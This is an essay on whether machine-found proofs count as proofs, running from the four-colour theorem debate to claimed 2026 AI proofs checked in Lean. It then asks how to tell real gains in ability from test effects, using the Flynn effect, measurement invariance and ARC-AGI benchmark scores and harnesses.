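Nobody seriously denied that Deep Blue had won its match, because the rules of chess define winning. People disagree much more about what a proof is, so when a machine produces one, they can deny that it has done the task at all. Philosophers began arguing about this in the late 1970s, over a computer-assisted proof of a theorem about colouring maps. They asked whether a new method of proof changes what a proof is, and paid little attention to whether the computer was intelligent.

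### How a computer helped to prove the four-colour theorem

In 1852 Francis Guthrie, a recent graduate in London, asked whether four colours are always enough to colour a map so that no two countries sharing a border have the same colour. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken of the University of Illinois proved in 1976 that four colours are enough.

Their proof followed the plan of a faulty one that Alfred Kempe published in 1879. Suppose some maps need five colours, and take one with the fewest countries. If it contains a country with only three neighbours, give that country's land to one of them. The new map has fewer countries, so four colours are enough for it. The three neighbours use at most three of these, which leaves a colour for the restored country. The original map therefore did not need five colours, so the smallest five-colour map cannot contain a country with three neighbours.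 Mathematicians call an arrangement *reducible* if the smallest five-colour map cannot contain it.

Kempe also showed that every map of the kind he needed to consider has at least one country with five or fewer neighbours. A list of arrangements is *unavoidable* if every map contains at least one of them. If everything on an unavoidable list is reducible, no map needs five colours. Kempe dealt correctly with countries that have up to four neighbours, but in 1890 Percy Heawood found a mistake in his argument for countries with five. Appel and Haken had to replace that case with many larger arrangements.

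They found the arrangements by *discharging*, a method Heinrich Heesch had introduced. Each country with k neighbours gets a charge of 6 − k. If there are V countries and E borders, the charges add up to 6V − 2E. Euler's formula gives E = 3V − 6 for these maps, so the total is always 12. Moving charge between countries by a fixed rule keeps the total at 12, so at least one country still has positive charge, and one can list every neighbourhood in which that could happen.

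Appel and Haken give a simple example for maps in which every country has at least five neighbours. Each five-neighbour country gives 1/5 of a unit of charge to every neighbour that has seven or more neighbours. It keeps some charge only if it touches a country with five or six neighbours. A seven-neighbour country starts at −1, so it becomes positive only if at least six of its neighbours are five-neighbour countries, in which case two of those touch each other. An eight-neighbour country starts at −2 and receives at most 8/5, and countries with more neighbours stay even further below zero. Every such map therefore contains a five-neighbour country next to one with five or six neighbours. Neither arrangement is reducible, so this rule does not prove the theorem, but it shows how simple arithmetic can establish a fact about every possible map.

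The final rule incorporated some 500 changes. Appel and Haken applied it by hand, analysing about 10,000 neighbourhoods, and used the computer to test whether arrangements were reducible. The test considers every way of colouring the ring of countries around an arrangement, and each extra country in the ring makes it take about four times as long. If a ring of 14 takes 25 minutes, a ring of 18 takes 4⁴ × 25 minutes, or more than 100 hours. They kept every ring to 14 countries or fewer. The proof used 1,482 reducible arrangements, and the work took 1,200 hours on three computers. The journal's referees checked the discharging from Appel and Haken's notes and used their own program to check the reducibility.

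In 1977 Haken's son gave a talk about the proof at Berkeley. *Proofs Versus Experiments* (Secco and Pereira, 2017) reports Appel as saying that listeners over forty could not believe that a proof by computer was correct, while those under forty could not believe that a proof with 700 pages of hand calculation was correct.

### Did the computer change what a proof is?

The philosopher Thomas Tymoczko argued in 1979 that it did. In outline, his argument was:

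1. A proof in the traditional sense convinces mathematicians, can be put into a formal language, and is *surveyable*, meaning that a person can look through it and verify it.
2. The four-colour proof is convincing and formalizable, but nobody could check the computer's calculations in a lifetime.
3. Mathematicians trust those calculations because of what experience has taught them about computers, so running the program is a kind of experiment.
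4. Mathematicians accept the theorem all the same.
5. So they have changed the concept of proof, and this is the first theorem that people know partly from experience.

Tymoczko compared the computer to Simon, an imaginary Martian genius whose fellow mathematicians accept as a theorem anything he says he has verified. Bondecka-Krzykowska (2004) replies in *The four-color theorem and its consequences for the philosophy of mathematics* that nobody has to trust the computer blindly, because other people can inspect the program, run it on different machines, or write another program and compare the results.

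In 1980 Paul Teller replied that Tymoczko had confused a proof with the checking of it. Teller argued that surveying is how people find out whether they have a proof, not part of what a proof is. A good mathematician's long proof does not become a proof in some special sense when a student cannot follow it, and Teller thought the same was true of a computer's proof that nobody could follow. In his view, the computer had changed only the method of checking. Malcolm and Putnam had disagreed about dreaming in much the same way.

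Tymoczko's two conclusions depend on different premises. The claim that people know the theorem partly from experience depends on how they came to trust the computer. The logician Dag Prawitz accepts this claim without thinking that "proof" has a new meaning, and he adds that a computer's report of a proof may deserve more trust than a person's. Michael Detlefsen and Mark Luker also accept the claim, but they deny that relying on experience is new, because people who calculate by hand do it too.

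The claim that the concept of proof has changed is right only if surveyability was part of the concept, and the history of this theorem suggests that it was not. Mathematicians surveyed Kempe's argument and accepted it for eleven years. When Heawood found the mistake in 1890, they concluded that Kempe had never had a proof, not that he had had one until then. As they already used the word "proof", mathematicians could survey and accept an argument that was not one.

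Tymoczko could reply that a proof must be both correct and surveyable. But then whether an argument is a proof would depend on how long people live and how fast they read, and mathematicians had not treated proofs that way. Bondecka-Krzykowska points out that many traditional proofs have had perhaps two readers besides their authors. She also reports that many mathematicians rejected the computer proof and kept calling the result a hypothesis. This looks more like a disagreement about whether the proof met a shared standard than a use of different concepts of proof.

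In 1997 another team published a simpler computer proof with 633 arrangements, and mathematicians accepted it at once, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Four-Color Theorem Gets a Rare New Proof* (2026). Georges Gonthier later produced a complete formal proof. In *Mathematical Methods and Human Thought in the Age of AI*, Klowden and Tao (2026) describe how mathematicians learned to handle computer proofs by publishing code that others can run and separating the calculations from the ideas. They say this moved the standards of proof towards those of the natural sciences. Teller could agree, as long as "standards" means what it takes to convince people that a proof is correct.

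### The proofs of 2026

As late as January 2026, Jeremy Avigad, a mathematician and philosopher at Carnegie Mellon, was telling audiences that AI had not substantially affected mathematics. His paper *The Future of Mathematics* (Avigad, 2026) lists the results that followed. In May, an OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture, a well-known claim about points in the plane. In July, Anthropic's model Fable disproved the Jacobian conjecture, an old problem in algebra, for three or more dimensions. On 8 September, OpenAI settled the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, by constructing a solution to the equations of fluid flow that breaks down after a finite time.

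OpenAI put its Navier–Stokes result into Lean, according to the blog Computational Complexity (2026). Lean is a language in which every step of a proof must follow by fixed rules, so a small program called a kernel can check the proof.

On 20 November Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. The hypothesis, which dates from 1859, concerns how the prime numbers are spread out. *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* (Aaronson, 2026) gives a simple version, which treats each number x as having a probability of 1/ln x of being prime. Under the hypothesis, the difference between the actual count of primes up to n and the sum of these probabilities grows little faster than √n. Up to a million, for example, the probabilities add up to about 78,627 and there are 78,498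 primes, a gap of 129, while √n is 1,000.

The proof consisted of about 17 million lines of Lean in 175,187 files, with no paper for people to read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages, according to Torres (2026), in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*. The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof as correct on four grounds:

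- Experts had already vetted the statement of the hypothesis in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics.
- Dozens of people had compiled the code without errors.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proves exactly that statement.
- Several kernels, written by different people in different programming languages, accepted the proof.

Two of the checkers have formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming that standard set theory is sound. They still run on physical computers, so the experimental element that Tymoczko described remains, though it is much smaller than in 1976.

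On 25 November Luke Sernau, with colleagues at Anthropic and Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines. It proves the same statements, and Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, reports that six kernels accepted it. Suppose a person could verify one line a minute for eight hours a day. The first version would take about 97 years and the second about five months. If a proof must be something that one person can check in a lifetime, the Riemann hypothesis was still unproved on 24 November and Sernau's team gave it its first proof the next day. That seems wrong. Sernau's team made an existing proof shorter. (A line of the short version may take longer to verify than a line of the long one, but the point does not depend on the exact rate.)

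The Riemann hypothesis and the Navier–Stokes result are both theorems now. The Riemann proof is hard to survey in a different way from the four-colour proof. Secco and Pereira find that Tymoczko used "survey" loosely, sometimes for checking every step and sometimes for taking in the whole. They borrow the terms *local* and *global* surveyability for these two senses. Appel and Haken's readers could see why an unavoidable list of reducible arrangements would prove the four-colour theorem, but could not check every arrangement by hand. Machines have checked every step of the Riemann proof several times, but few people can yet see why the steps lead to the result. Rubinstein's 265-page draft guide, written with the help of three AI systems, so far reduces the central inequality to thirteen hypotheses that it does not prove.

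### Must a proof be understood?

In *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, De Toffoli and Duede argue that people need more from a proof than a machine's certificate. They argue that mathematicians value proofs because a proof gives them a reason to believe a theorem without relying on anyone's word. In principle, a reader can work through it alone and see that it is right. That requires a proof to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history proofs were both, because anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true. The magazine's introduction to the essay calls this "a radical new definition" of proof and adds that a proof must provide insight and understanding.

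Much of this is not new. In 1994 the mathematician William Thurston wrote that mathematicians should measure their success by whether they help people to understand mathematics and think about it more clearly, not by how many theorems they produce. He thought the controversy over the four-colour proof came from a continuing desire for human understanding and had little to do with doubts about the proof's correctness. Tymoczko had already made a human reader part of the concept of proof in 1979.

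But Thurston and Tymoczko made different claims. Thurston said what proofs are good for, and he could want a better proof of the four-colour theorem without denying that Appel and Haken had one. Carsten Thomassen, a Danish graph theorist, takes the same attitude. In March 2026 he and five colleagues posted another computer proof of the theorem. It uses 8,202 arrangements and yields a much faster way of colouring maps. He told Quanta Magazine that he would still like a proof without a computer, and would never stop thinking about it.

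De Toffoli and Duede may mean only that an unintelligible proof lacks most of what makes proofs worth having, which is Thurston's view. If they mean that it is no proof at all, their claim is hard to reconcile with the standard account of proof, which they themselves describe. On that account, an ordinary readable proof establishes its theorem because mathematicians could in principle turn it into a formal one. A Lean proof would then be what makes readable proofs trustworthy, so it would be odd not to call it a proof. De Toffoli and Duede suggest that mathematicians may now want to "articulate a new ideal" of proof. This is a fair proposal, but adopting a new ideal would not show that unintelligible proofs failed to meet the old one.

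Views published before November also help to settle which kind of change this is. In *The concept of proof within the context of machine mathematics*, Paulson (2023) wrote that if automation ever found truly deep proofs, mathematicians would have to insist on intelligible justifications as well. In March 2026 Klowden and Tao warned of "odorless" proofs, which pass every formal test but give far less insight than people expect. An experienced mathematician, they wrote, can usually smell whether an argument is any good before checking it, partly because it has a narrative that shows which steps matter most. Weatherall and Wolfson (2026) likewise separated a proof's formal correctness from its epistemic value, meaning how well it serves the purposes of proofs in mathematical practice. All of them were already prepared to call such a thing a proof while asking for more. Someone who held one of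 these views can therefore call the Riemann proof correct but disappointing without changing their standard or their concept, but if they now say that there is no proof, they have changed what they mean by the word.

Making understanding part of the definition of proof also creates practical difficulties. Aaronson expects mathematicians to be satisfied only when they can explain the ideas and reconstruct them for themselves, which he thinks will probably take years. If proof required understanding, the Riemann hypothesis would become proved at some point during those years, but nobody could say when, or how many people would have to understand the argument. Philosophers have offered several accounts of mathematical understanding, as an essay in Boston Review observes, and no two of them agree.

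Some machine proofs are readable. Torres reports that Terence Tao ranked three AI-assisted results announced on 20 November by how well people had understood them. The best understood was a readable argument about the equations for fluids without friction, and the least understood was the Riemann proof. Three researchers whom Torres cites argue that the Lean proof of September's Navier–Stokes result does not correspond to the written proof that came with it. The Lean proof still establishes the theorem, but the written argument may not have been checked by any machine.

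### What mathematicians wanted, and what they rewarded

Many mathematicians who now say that theorems were never the point quote Thurston. Avigad (2026), in *Mathematical Understanding*, and Bessis (2026), in *The fall of the theorem economy*, both begin with him. Bessis, a former research mathematician, distinguishes official mathematics, the chain of deductions from axioms, from the secret mathematics of intuition that people use to find and understand it. But he also says that under the profession's unwritten rules, definitions earned no credit, explaining things counted against you, and the best jobs went to those who had proved the hardest theorems. He quotes the English mathematician G. H. Hardy, who called exposition "work for second-rate minds".

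Bessis uses his own career as one example. He thinks his most original work was a pair of definitions in a paper he never submitted to a journal. His standing rose instead because of a more tedious paper that used one of those definitions to settle a well-known conjecture. One career cannot show how a whole profession behaves, but Hardy's remark shows that at least one eminent mathematician openly defended the ranking.

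Litt (2026), in *A beginning for mathematics*, explains how both things could be true. Mathematicians had various goals, including understanding, but in practice they measured success by theorems. This worked well enough while hardly anyone could prove a hard theorem without understanding a good deal of mathematics. Machines can now prove such theorems without giving any person that understanding, so a proof is no longer a reliable sign of it. Similarly, winning at chess was a fair sign of wider abilities until a machine won without them.

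Litt goes further and argues that proving theorems could never have been the goal because it would be trivial to automate: a computer could start from the axioms and apply the rules of deduction forever. But mathematicians wanted proofs of particular theorems, such as the Riemann hypothesis, and a computer that listed theorems blindly would not reach one of those in any realistic time. Machines did work in 2026 that was hard by the profession's own measure, and it would be unfair to use the measure's faults as a reason to call that work easy afterwards.

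Avigad (2026), in *What is mathematics now, and what should it be?*, is more willing to say that mathematics itself may change, as it has before. In the late nineteenth century Richard Dedekind and others moved it away from explicit calculation and towards abstract structures defined by axioms. As late as 1964 the number theorist Carl Ludwig Siegel compared an author in the newer style to a pig rooting up a beautiful garden. Avigad thinks mathematicians again have to decide what they value, and he objects to the assumption that AI's only use in mathematics is to prove theorems for people. His position doesn't depend on mathematicians having always held the values they settle on now, whereas anyone who claims that understanding was always the only thing that counted has to show this and reconcile it with Hardy's views.

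### Ord's sequence

*Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, an essay the philosopher Toby Ord published in August 2026, before the Navier–Stokes and Riemann results, treats proof as one stage in a long history of automation. Eminent mathematicians once spent about half their working lives on numerical calculation, which calculators and computers took over during the twentieth century. Over the past forty years, programs such as Mathematica have taken over most symbolic manipulation, such as solving equations and finding integrals. Machines are now taking over proof. Ord argues that two deeper kinds of work remain: choosing which questions to ask and inventing new fields.

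Ord begins his case for questions with how many there are. An 80-character line of text drawn from 100 symbols can be written in 10¹⁶⁰ ways. Even if only one in 10⁶⁰ of these lines makes mathematical sense, a machine that settled one statement every microsecond would need more than 10⁸⁶ years to settle them all. To make progress, a mathematician or machine has to find the important questions without considering most of the unimportant ones. People can do this, but Ord found very little evidence about whether AI systems can.

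Ord also tries to measure how much of the work lies in the question. If a theorem takes 200 bits to state, the yes-or-no question contains 199 of them, and the answer supplies only one. But this measures the length of the answer, not the difficulty of finding it. The answer to Bernhard Riemann's question was also one bit, and finding it took 167 years and 17 million lines.

Ord bases his argument about new fields on history. Nineteenth-century mathematicians worked out the geometry of curved spaces and of higher dimensions, and Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas to Euclid in an afternoon by drawing in the sand. Yet nobody thought of them for another two thousand years, and a lack of skill at deduction doesn't explain the delay.

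These examples are much older than AI, so Ord is right that mathematics always included more than proof. His ranking is more questionable. He admits that many mathematicians consider proof much more fundamental than calculation, and he presents the view that other work matters more as his own opinion. His phrase "mere calculation" shows how such a ranking can shift, since people once admired calculation too, until low-paid workers took it over. If mathematicians come to speak of "mere proof", they will have lowered its standing after the fact, even if everything Ord says about the other activities is true.

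Ord does not move the goalposts himself, because he does not deny that machines prove theorems. He also named the next tests before machines had passed them, and said that AI might pass them very quickly. Anyone who agreed with him in August 2026 should be impressed if a machine opens a field that mathematicians then choose to work in.

Litt thinks mathematicians would be unwise to retreat to whatever machines still do badly, including asking questions, because machines improve faster than universities can reorganize. He expects people to have a place even if machines surpass them at everything, because a machine's answer does not by itself give anyone understanding. This is a claim about what people need, so no future success by a machine could refute it, and it cannot be used to judge whether the machine is intelligent. A mathematician can find the Riemann proof nearly worthless for human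 understanding and still think that finding it took great intelligence.

To judge that, people would need to know more about how Alpöge and Claude found the proof. Many had expected the problem to need a deep new insight. Zador, who notes that he is not a mathematician, writes in *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof* that the proof needed no new kind of mathematics, as far as mathematicians can yet tell, and compares Claude's approach to Deep Blue's search. The Lean and Mathlib communities look forward to work that will explain "the new ideas in this proof". If Zador is right, the case resembles chess, and people should give up the belief that such a problem requires deep insight. If the proof turns out to contain deep new ideas, they can keep that belief, but will have to decide how much of the insight came from Claude and how much from Alpöge, who spent months guiding it. Deep Blue's programmers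 could explain its method on the day it won, but mathematicians will have to understand the Riemann proof better before they can say which of these happened.

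## Telling a gain in ability from a gain on the test

Psychologists have faced a version of this problem with surprising successes by people. Through much of the twentieth century, average IQ scores in the United States rose by about three points a decade. Some countries gained seven or eight, according to *Wait, Where’s the Flynn Effect on the WAIS-5?*. Psychologists call this rise the *Flynn effect* after James Flynn, a political scientist in New Zealand who documented it in the 1980s. It had been easy to miss because publishers reset the average to 100 whenever they revise a test. Flynn found it partly by looking at people who had taken both an old and a new edition. They scored higher when he compared them with the older generation than with the newer one.

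### Did people become more intelligent?

If the scores measure intelligence, the gains are hard to believe. Three points a decade is 30 points a century, so the average person of 1900 would score about 70 by the standards of 2000. That is around the usual cut-off for intellectual disability, yet people in 1900 ran railways and governments. Flynn concluded in 1987 that IQ tests measure something only weakly linked to intelligence. He gave up the bridge claim that a much higher score requires much more intelligence, as Hofstadter gave up his bridge claim about chess.

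He later suggested that schooling and modern work had taught people to sort things into abstract categories. A child in 1900 who was asked what dogs and rabbits have in common might have said that you use dogs to hunt rabbits. The test gives marks for saying that both are mammals. The child's answer reflects a habit of thinking about what animals are for, not stupidity.

Other researchers think that some of the gain was real, because health, nutrition and schooling improved over the same period and people also grew taller. *To g or Not to g?* cites studies that found the effect slowing or reversing in developed countries in recent decades, and others that attribute the apparent reversal to problems with the methods used.

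### Measurement invariance

Comparing the average scores of two generations assumes that the test measures the same thing in the same way in both, as Beaujean (2014) points out. Psychologists call this property *measurement invariance*. A test has it if people of equal ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever group or period they come from. A common model of each part of a test is:

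score = intercept + loading × ability + error

The intercept is the average score of people whose ability is zero on the chosen scale. The loading is how many points each extra unit of ability adds. The error covers luck and anything peculiar to that part of the test. In this model, full invariance requires the same intercept, the same loading and the same spread of errors in every group.

Suppose that in 1950 two subtests, Similarities and Vocabulary, both follow the rule 50 + 6 × ability. Average ability is 0, so both averages are 50. A generation later the average for Similarities is 56 and the average for Vocabulary is still 50. If ability rose by some amount d and nothing else changed, then 6d = 6 and also 6d = 0, which is impossible. At least one subtest must have changed its relation to ability, but the averages do not show which:

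| Explanation | Rise in ability | Similarities intercept | Vocabulary intercept |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarities became easier | 0 | 56 | 50 |
| Ability rose, and Vocabulary became harder | 1 | 50 | 44 |
| Some of each | ½ | 53 | 47 |

More subtests make it easier to tell a gain in ability from a gain on the test. If eight out of ten rise in proportion to their loadings, it is natural to conclude that the other two changed, though this assumes that most of the test stayed the same.

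The explanations also imply different things about individuals. If Similarities became easier, a score of 56 meant above-average ability in 1950 and only average ability a generation later.

### What happened to the IQ scores

In 2004 Jelte Wicherts and colleagues applied this reasoning to five data sets from the Netherlands, Denmark and Estonia, each covering two generations who had taken the same test. They checked whether the model could fit both generations at once when only the underlying abilities could differ between them. A rise in those abilities could not explain the whole pattern of gains in any of the five data sets.

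Armstrong and Woodley (2013) use this result to argue that the Flynn effect is not a gain in general intelligence. They also cite an analysis of more than 17,000 people. If only general ability had risen, scores should have risen most on the subtests with the highest loadings on it. The analysis instead found a correlation of −0.38 between loadings and gains, so scores tended to rise least on the subtests that best measure general ability.

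Both results are strong evidence that general ability was not the only cause, but they are compatible with some real gain in ability. People could also have improved at something narrower than general ability but broader than taking tests, such as the habit of abstract classification that Flynn describes.

Later research by Olev Must and Aasa Must found that Estonian pupils in 2006 left fewer questions blank than those in the 1930s and gave more wrong answers as well as more right ones, which suggests that they guessed more. Guessing raises the intercept without raising ability.

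In 2013 the psychologists Fox and Mitchum proposed a less trivial cause. They argued that people born later more readily match parts of a puzzle that look different but play the same role. *Confirming the Cognition of Rising Scores* reports that this proposal can predict which questions within a single test will show the largest gains. If it is right, the tests were not invariant because people had learned a new way of comparing things, which could help them well beyond the test.

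Some tests pass the check. Oberleiter, Patzl and colleagues (2024), in *Measurement-Invariant Fluid Anti-Flynn Effects in Population—Representative German Student Samples (2012–2022)*, reported a decline in German students' reasoning about figures on tests that remained invariant. In that case, it is more reasonable to say that the ability itself declined.

### When the judge changes as well

IQ tests have an answer key, but many measurements depend on someone's judgement, and that judgement can change too. Robert Golembiewski, Keith Billingsley and Samuel Yeager described this problem in 1976. They studied workplace improvement programmes in which employees filled in the same ratings before and after. *The measurement and control of beta change* sets out the three kinds of change they named alpha, beta and gamma.

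A manager might rate her own listening at 4 out of 5 before a training course and 3 after it. She may have become a worse listener, which would be a real change (alpha). The course may have shown her how well other people listen, so that she now marks the same behaviour more strictly, which would be recalibration (beta). Or she may have started to count noticing what people leave unsaid as part of listening, which would be redefinition (gamma).

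| Kind of change | The manager | AI |
|---|---|---|
| Real change | Listens better or worse than before | The machine changes, and a new model solves problems that the old one could not |
| Recalibration | Marks the same listening more strictly | The test standard changes, through harder problems or stricter scoring |
| Redefinition | Counts different things as listening | The concept changes, and "intelligence" comes to mean something else |

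One way to separate the first two is to ask the manager, after the course, how well she listened before it. If she now says 2, her listening has improved from 2 to 3 by her present standard, and that standard has become two points stricter. Her memory may be unreliable, though. To detect redefinition, researchers look at which answers rise and fall together. If her ratings for listening used to track her ratings for patience and now track her ratings for curiosity, she probably means something new by "listening".

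AI researchers have an advantage over the manager because they are judging a machine rather than themselves. If they keep an old model, they can give it the same test as a new one, under the same conditions, and see how much the machine has changed.

### Benchmarks and human exams

AI researchers call their standard tests *benchmarks*. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) argues that researchers mostly report benchmark results as if they were the abilities themselves. A model that does well on a set of mathematics problems, for example, gets credit for mathematical reasoning. *Construct validity* is the extent to which a test measures what its name suggests. *Measuring what Matters* (2025) reviewed how 445 articles from leading conferences had dealt with construct validity, and called for better practice and reporting. It warns that a high score on a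 benchmark with low validity may be irrelevant or even misleading.

A model's test scores can have both low validity and invariance problems if the model read the questions, or many like them, during training. Its score then rises by more than its ability does. As in the Estonian case, the intercept has moved, meaning that the same level of ability now produces a higher score.

A score on an exam written for people may not mean the same thing for a machine. Chilson and Schwitzgebel give this warning about IQ tests, and Tom Sühr and colleagues made the same argument in 2025. Sühr and others had earlier given personality questionnaires to language models, which often agreed both that they were introverted and that they were extraverted. It is therefore doubtful that the answers measured what they measure in people.

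Checking an ability test for invariance between people and models is difficult. Statisticians estimate loadings from how scores vary together across many test-takers, but there are only a few dozen leading models, many of them closely related. Researchers can still find models with combinations of results that nobody would expect from one person. For example, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol solved the cycle double cover conjecture, a long-standing problem in mathematics, but scored only 7.8 per cent on a set of puzzle games that ordinary people can solve.

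### The ARC tests

Those puzzle games belong to ARC-AGI-3, the latest test in the series that Chollet began in 2019. The series is useful for distinguishing real change, recalibration and redefinition because its designers began by defining intelligence as efficiency in acquiring skills and have kept that definition.

In the original test, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns the first grid in each pair into the second, and applies it to a new grid. ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, keeps this format but requires several steps or several rules at once. A typical task takes people about 300 seconds, compared with 30 in the original, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the ARC Prize Foundation's paper introducing the third version.

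ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small games. The player sees a board of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most seven kinds of action, with no instructions and no stated goal. The designers exclude words, numbers and cultural symbols, and at least two members of the public had to solve each game completely on first meeting it. The score also depends on how many actions a player needs. Leaving out a cap, each level that a machine completes earns:

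(human actions ÷ machine actions)²

The human number of actions for each level comes from a mid-ranking player among those who finished it. A machine that needs twice as many actions scores 25 per cent on that level. If it finished every level but took five times the human number, the most the official tests allow, it would score only 4 per cent overall. We therefore can't tell from the low scores of March 2026 what share of the levels the models could finish.

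| Test | Early score | Score in November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | 3% (OpenAI's o3, May 2025) | 95.8% (GPT-6.2 Astra) |
| ARC-AGI-3 | Under 1% (all leading models tested, March 2026) | 70.3% on the standard setup, 100% on an adapted one (GPT-6.2 Astra) |

The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* used the early score as evidence that human-level AI was not close. ARC Prize's *Results* lists scores of 95.8 and 100 per cent. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, quotes the organization's figure of 70.3 per cent.

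### Ability or practice?

The designers did not make ARC-AGI-2 easier between May 2025 and November 2026, so an easier test cannot explain the rise from 3 to 95.8 per cent. But the way companies train their models may have changed what the score means. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the designers say they believe leading models overfitted the first two tests, whether or not anyone intended it. A developer can have a model invent puzzles of the same kind, solve them, check the answers and train on the successful solutions. After millions of such puzzles, the hidden test puzzles are no longer very new to the model.

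Their evidence includes a line from the reasoning of Google's Gemini 3. The prompt gave colours only as numbers and did not mention ARC, but the model wrote that 3 was green and 6 was magenta, which is the colour code ARC uses. This is good evidence that ARC puzzles were well represented in the model's training, but it doesn't show how much of the model's score came from them.

If practice explained most of the gain on ARC-AGI-2, models should have done badly when the format changed, and at first they did. In July 2026 GPT-5.6 scored 92.5 per cent on ARC-AGI-2 and 7.8 per cent on ARC-AGI-3. This pattern resembles the example with Similarities and Vocabulary, but a single growing ability could also produce it. The straight-line model does not hold near 0 and 100 per cent, so scores on an easy test can approach the maximum before scores on a hard test rise at all.

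A reversal of rank between the two tests would be more informative, because if both scores depend on one ability, the abler model should do better on both, apart from chance. In the July scores, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 was slightly below GPT-5.6 on ARC-AGI-2, with 90.4 per cent, but far above it on ARC-AGI-3, with 30.2 per cent. This could mean that the games require an ability that Opus 5 had and GPT-5.6 lacked, though OpenAI explained the result differently.

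### One model, two scores

A *harness* is the software around a model that controls what the model sees, what it can remember and which tools it can use. The official harness for the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark discarded the model's reasoning after every action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports running GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own harness, where one setting kept the reasoning from one move to the next and the other summarized old material when the record grew too long. In that harness, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first level under official conditions.

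The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports OpenAI's argument that a benchmark always measures the technical setup as well as the model. ARC Prize replied that it keeps comparisons fair by using one setup without any provider's special settings. Both points are reasonable, but identical conditions can still favor some models over others. If one company's models depend more on their earlier reasoning, a setup that discards it lowers their scores more. The test then lacks invariance between companies, and the reversal in July may be weak evidence about ability.

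GPT-6 Astra's results in September showed that a test score can rise without a change in the model. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model scored at most 62.7 per cent with the standard harness, which let it carry forward only the notes it wrote. With an adapter that preserved its reasoning, it reached 99.9 per cent, and it scored 96.7 per cent even at the lowest reasoning setting.

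TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that many reports, including TNW's own, compared the new model's 99.9 per cent with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8 per cent. That comparison changes both the model and the harness. With the standard harness, the new model scores 62.7 per cent and the older one 7.8, so 55 points of the difference come from the better model. The other 37 points come from giving the new model a different harness. The effect of a harness is not fixed, however, since similar settings used by OpenAI had roughly tripled the older model's score.

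Which of Astra's scores is fairer depends on the comparison. People who play the games remember what they were thinking on the previous move, so the adapter puts the model in a position closer to theirs. The standard harness is more like making someone with no memory of the game play from their own notes. A common setup makes more sense for comparing one company's model with another's, provided it does not favour one of them. ARC Prize now reports both kinds of score.

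Memory is different from help with the puzzles themselves. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that one specially built harness raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0 to 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game and left it at 0 on another. The benchmark's designers concluded that scores with such a harness mostly reflect the human intelligence that went into building it. OpenAI's adapter contains no strategies for these games, so this objection does not apply to Astra's score of 99.9 per cent.

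This objection has more force against systems built to win ARC competitions. Frieder (2026), in *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents*, describes one that combined an openly available model with many pieces of engineering. On the ARC-AGI-3 games, each copy of the model tried short bursts of actions and kept files of rules it had confirmed or ruled out. The best versions scored 87.2 per cent on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2 and 75.6 per cent on the one for ARC-AGI-3, and Frieder doesn't credit any single component. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that four teams passed 85 per cent on the private ARC-AGI-2 test, where the previous year's winner scored 24 per cent. Frieder's system worked out each game's rules itself, but a person decided that it should test guesses and write down the results.

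### Better measurement or a moved standard?

When models did well on one ARC test, the designers released a harder one. They say openly that the target moves, because they aim to measure the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level general intelligence, which changes whenever AI improves. They define general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. So they have changed the test standard but kept roughly the same definition.

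ARC-AGI-2 recalibrated the earlier test by keeping the same kind of puzzle but requiring deeper reasoning.

ARC-AGI-3 changed more. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), published before the test's release, said that success would require new capabilities, including exploration, planning, memory and finding a goal. ARC Prize's *Leaderboard* now says that the first two versions measured "passive fluid intelligence". Anyone who took a high score on the first test as a sign of intelligence without qualification could fairly complain that ARC Prize added the word "passive" only later.

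The change has a good defence, though, because counting actions measures how much experience a player needs in a new game, which is part of Chollet's definition. The grid puzzles mostly recorded whether a system got the answer, so in this respect the third test measures the old quantity better. It still leaves out the enormous amount of training a model received before the first move, which Chollet's formula also counts. Adding exploration and goal-finding widens the range of skills tested, which the definition permits but does not require.

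The designers also describe every version as "easy for humans, hard for AI". This rule helps them find weaknesses, but it makes the first scores on each new test a poor guide to how far machines are behind people. Suppose people can do 100 kinds of task and machines can do 90 of them. Machines would score zero on a test of the other ten. If they learned five of those the next year, their score would rise to 50 per cent, although their share of all the tasks would rise only from 90 to 95 per cent. Real tests are less selective than this, but the more a test favours tasks that machines fail, the more it exaggerates the gap at first and the progress later.

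ARC Prize had expected machines to keep needing more actions than people, even after they could solve the games. But with the adapter and the highest reasoning setting, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96 per cent of levels. ARC Prize reported that its hypothesis had failed and did not change the scoring rule to avoid that result. It also declined to call Astra a general intelligence. It had said at the launch that a perfect score would not prove general intelligence, and it explained that the games have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike much of the world.

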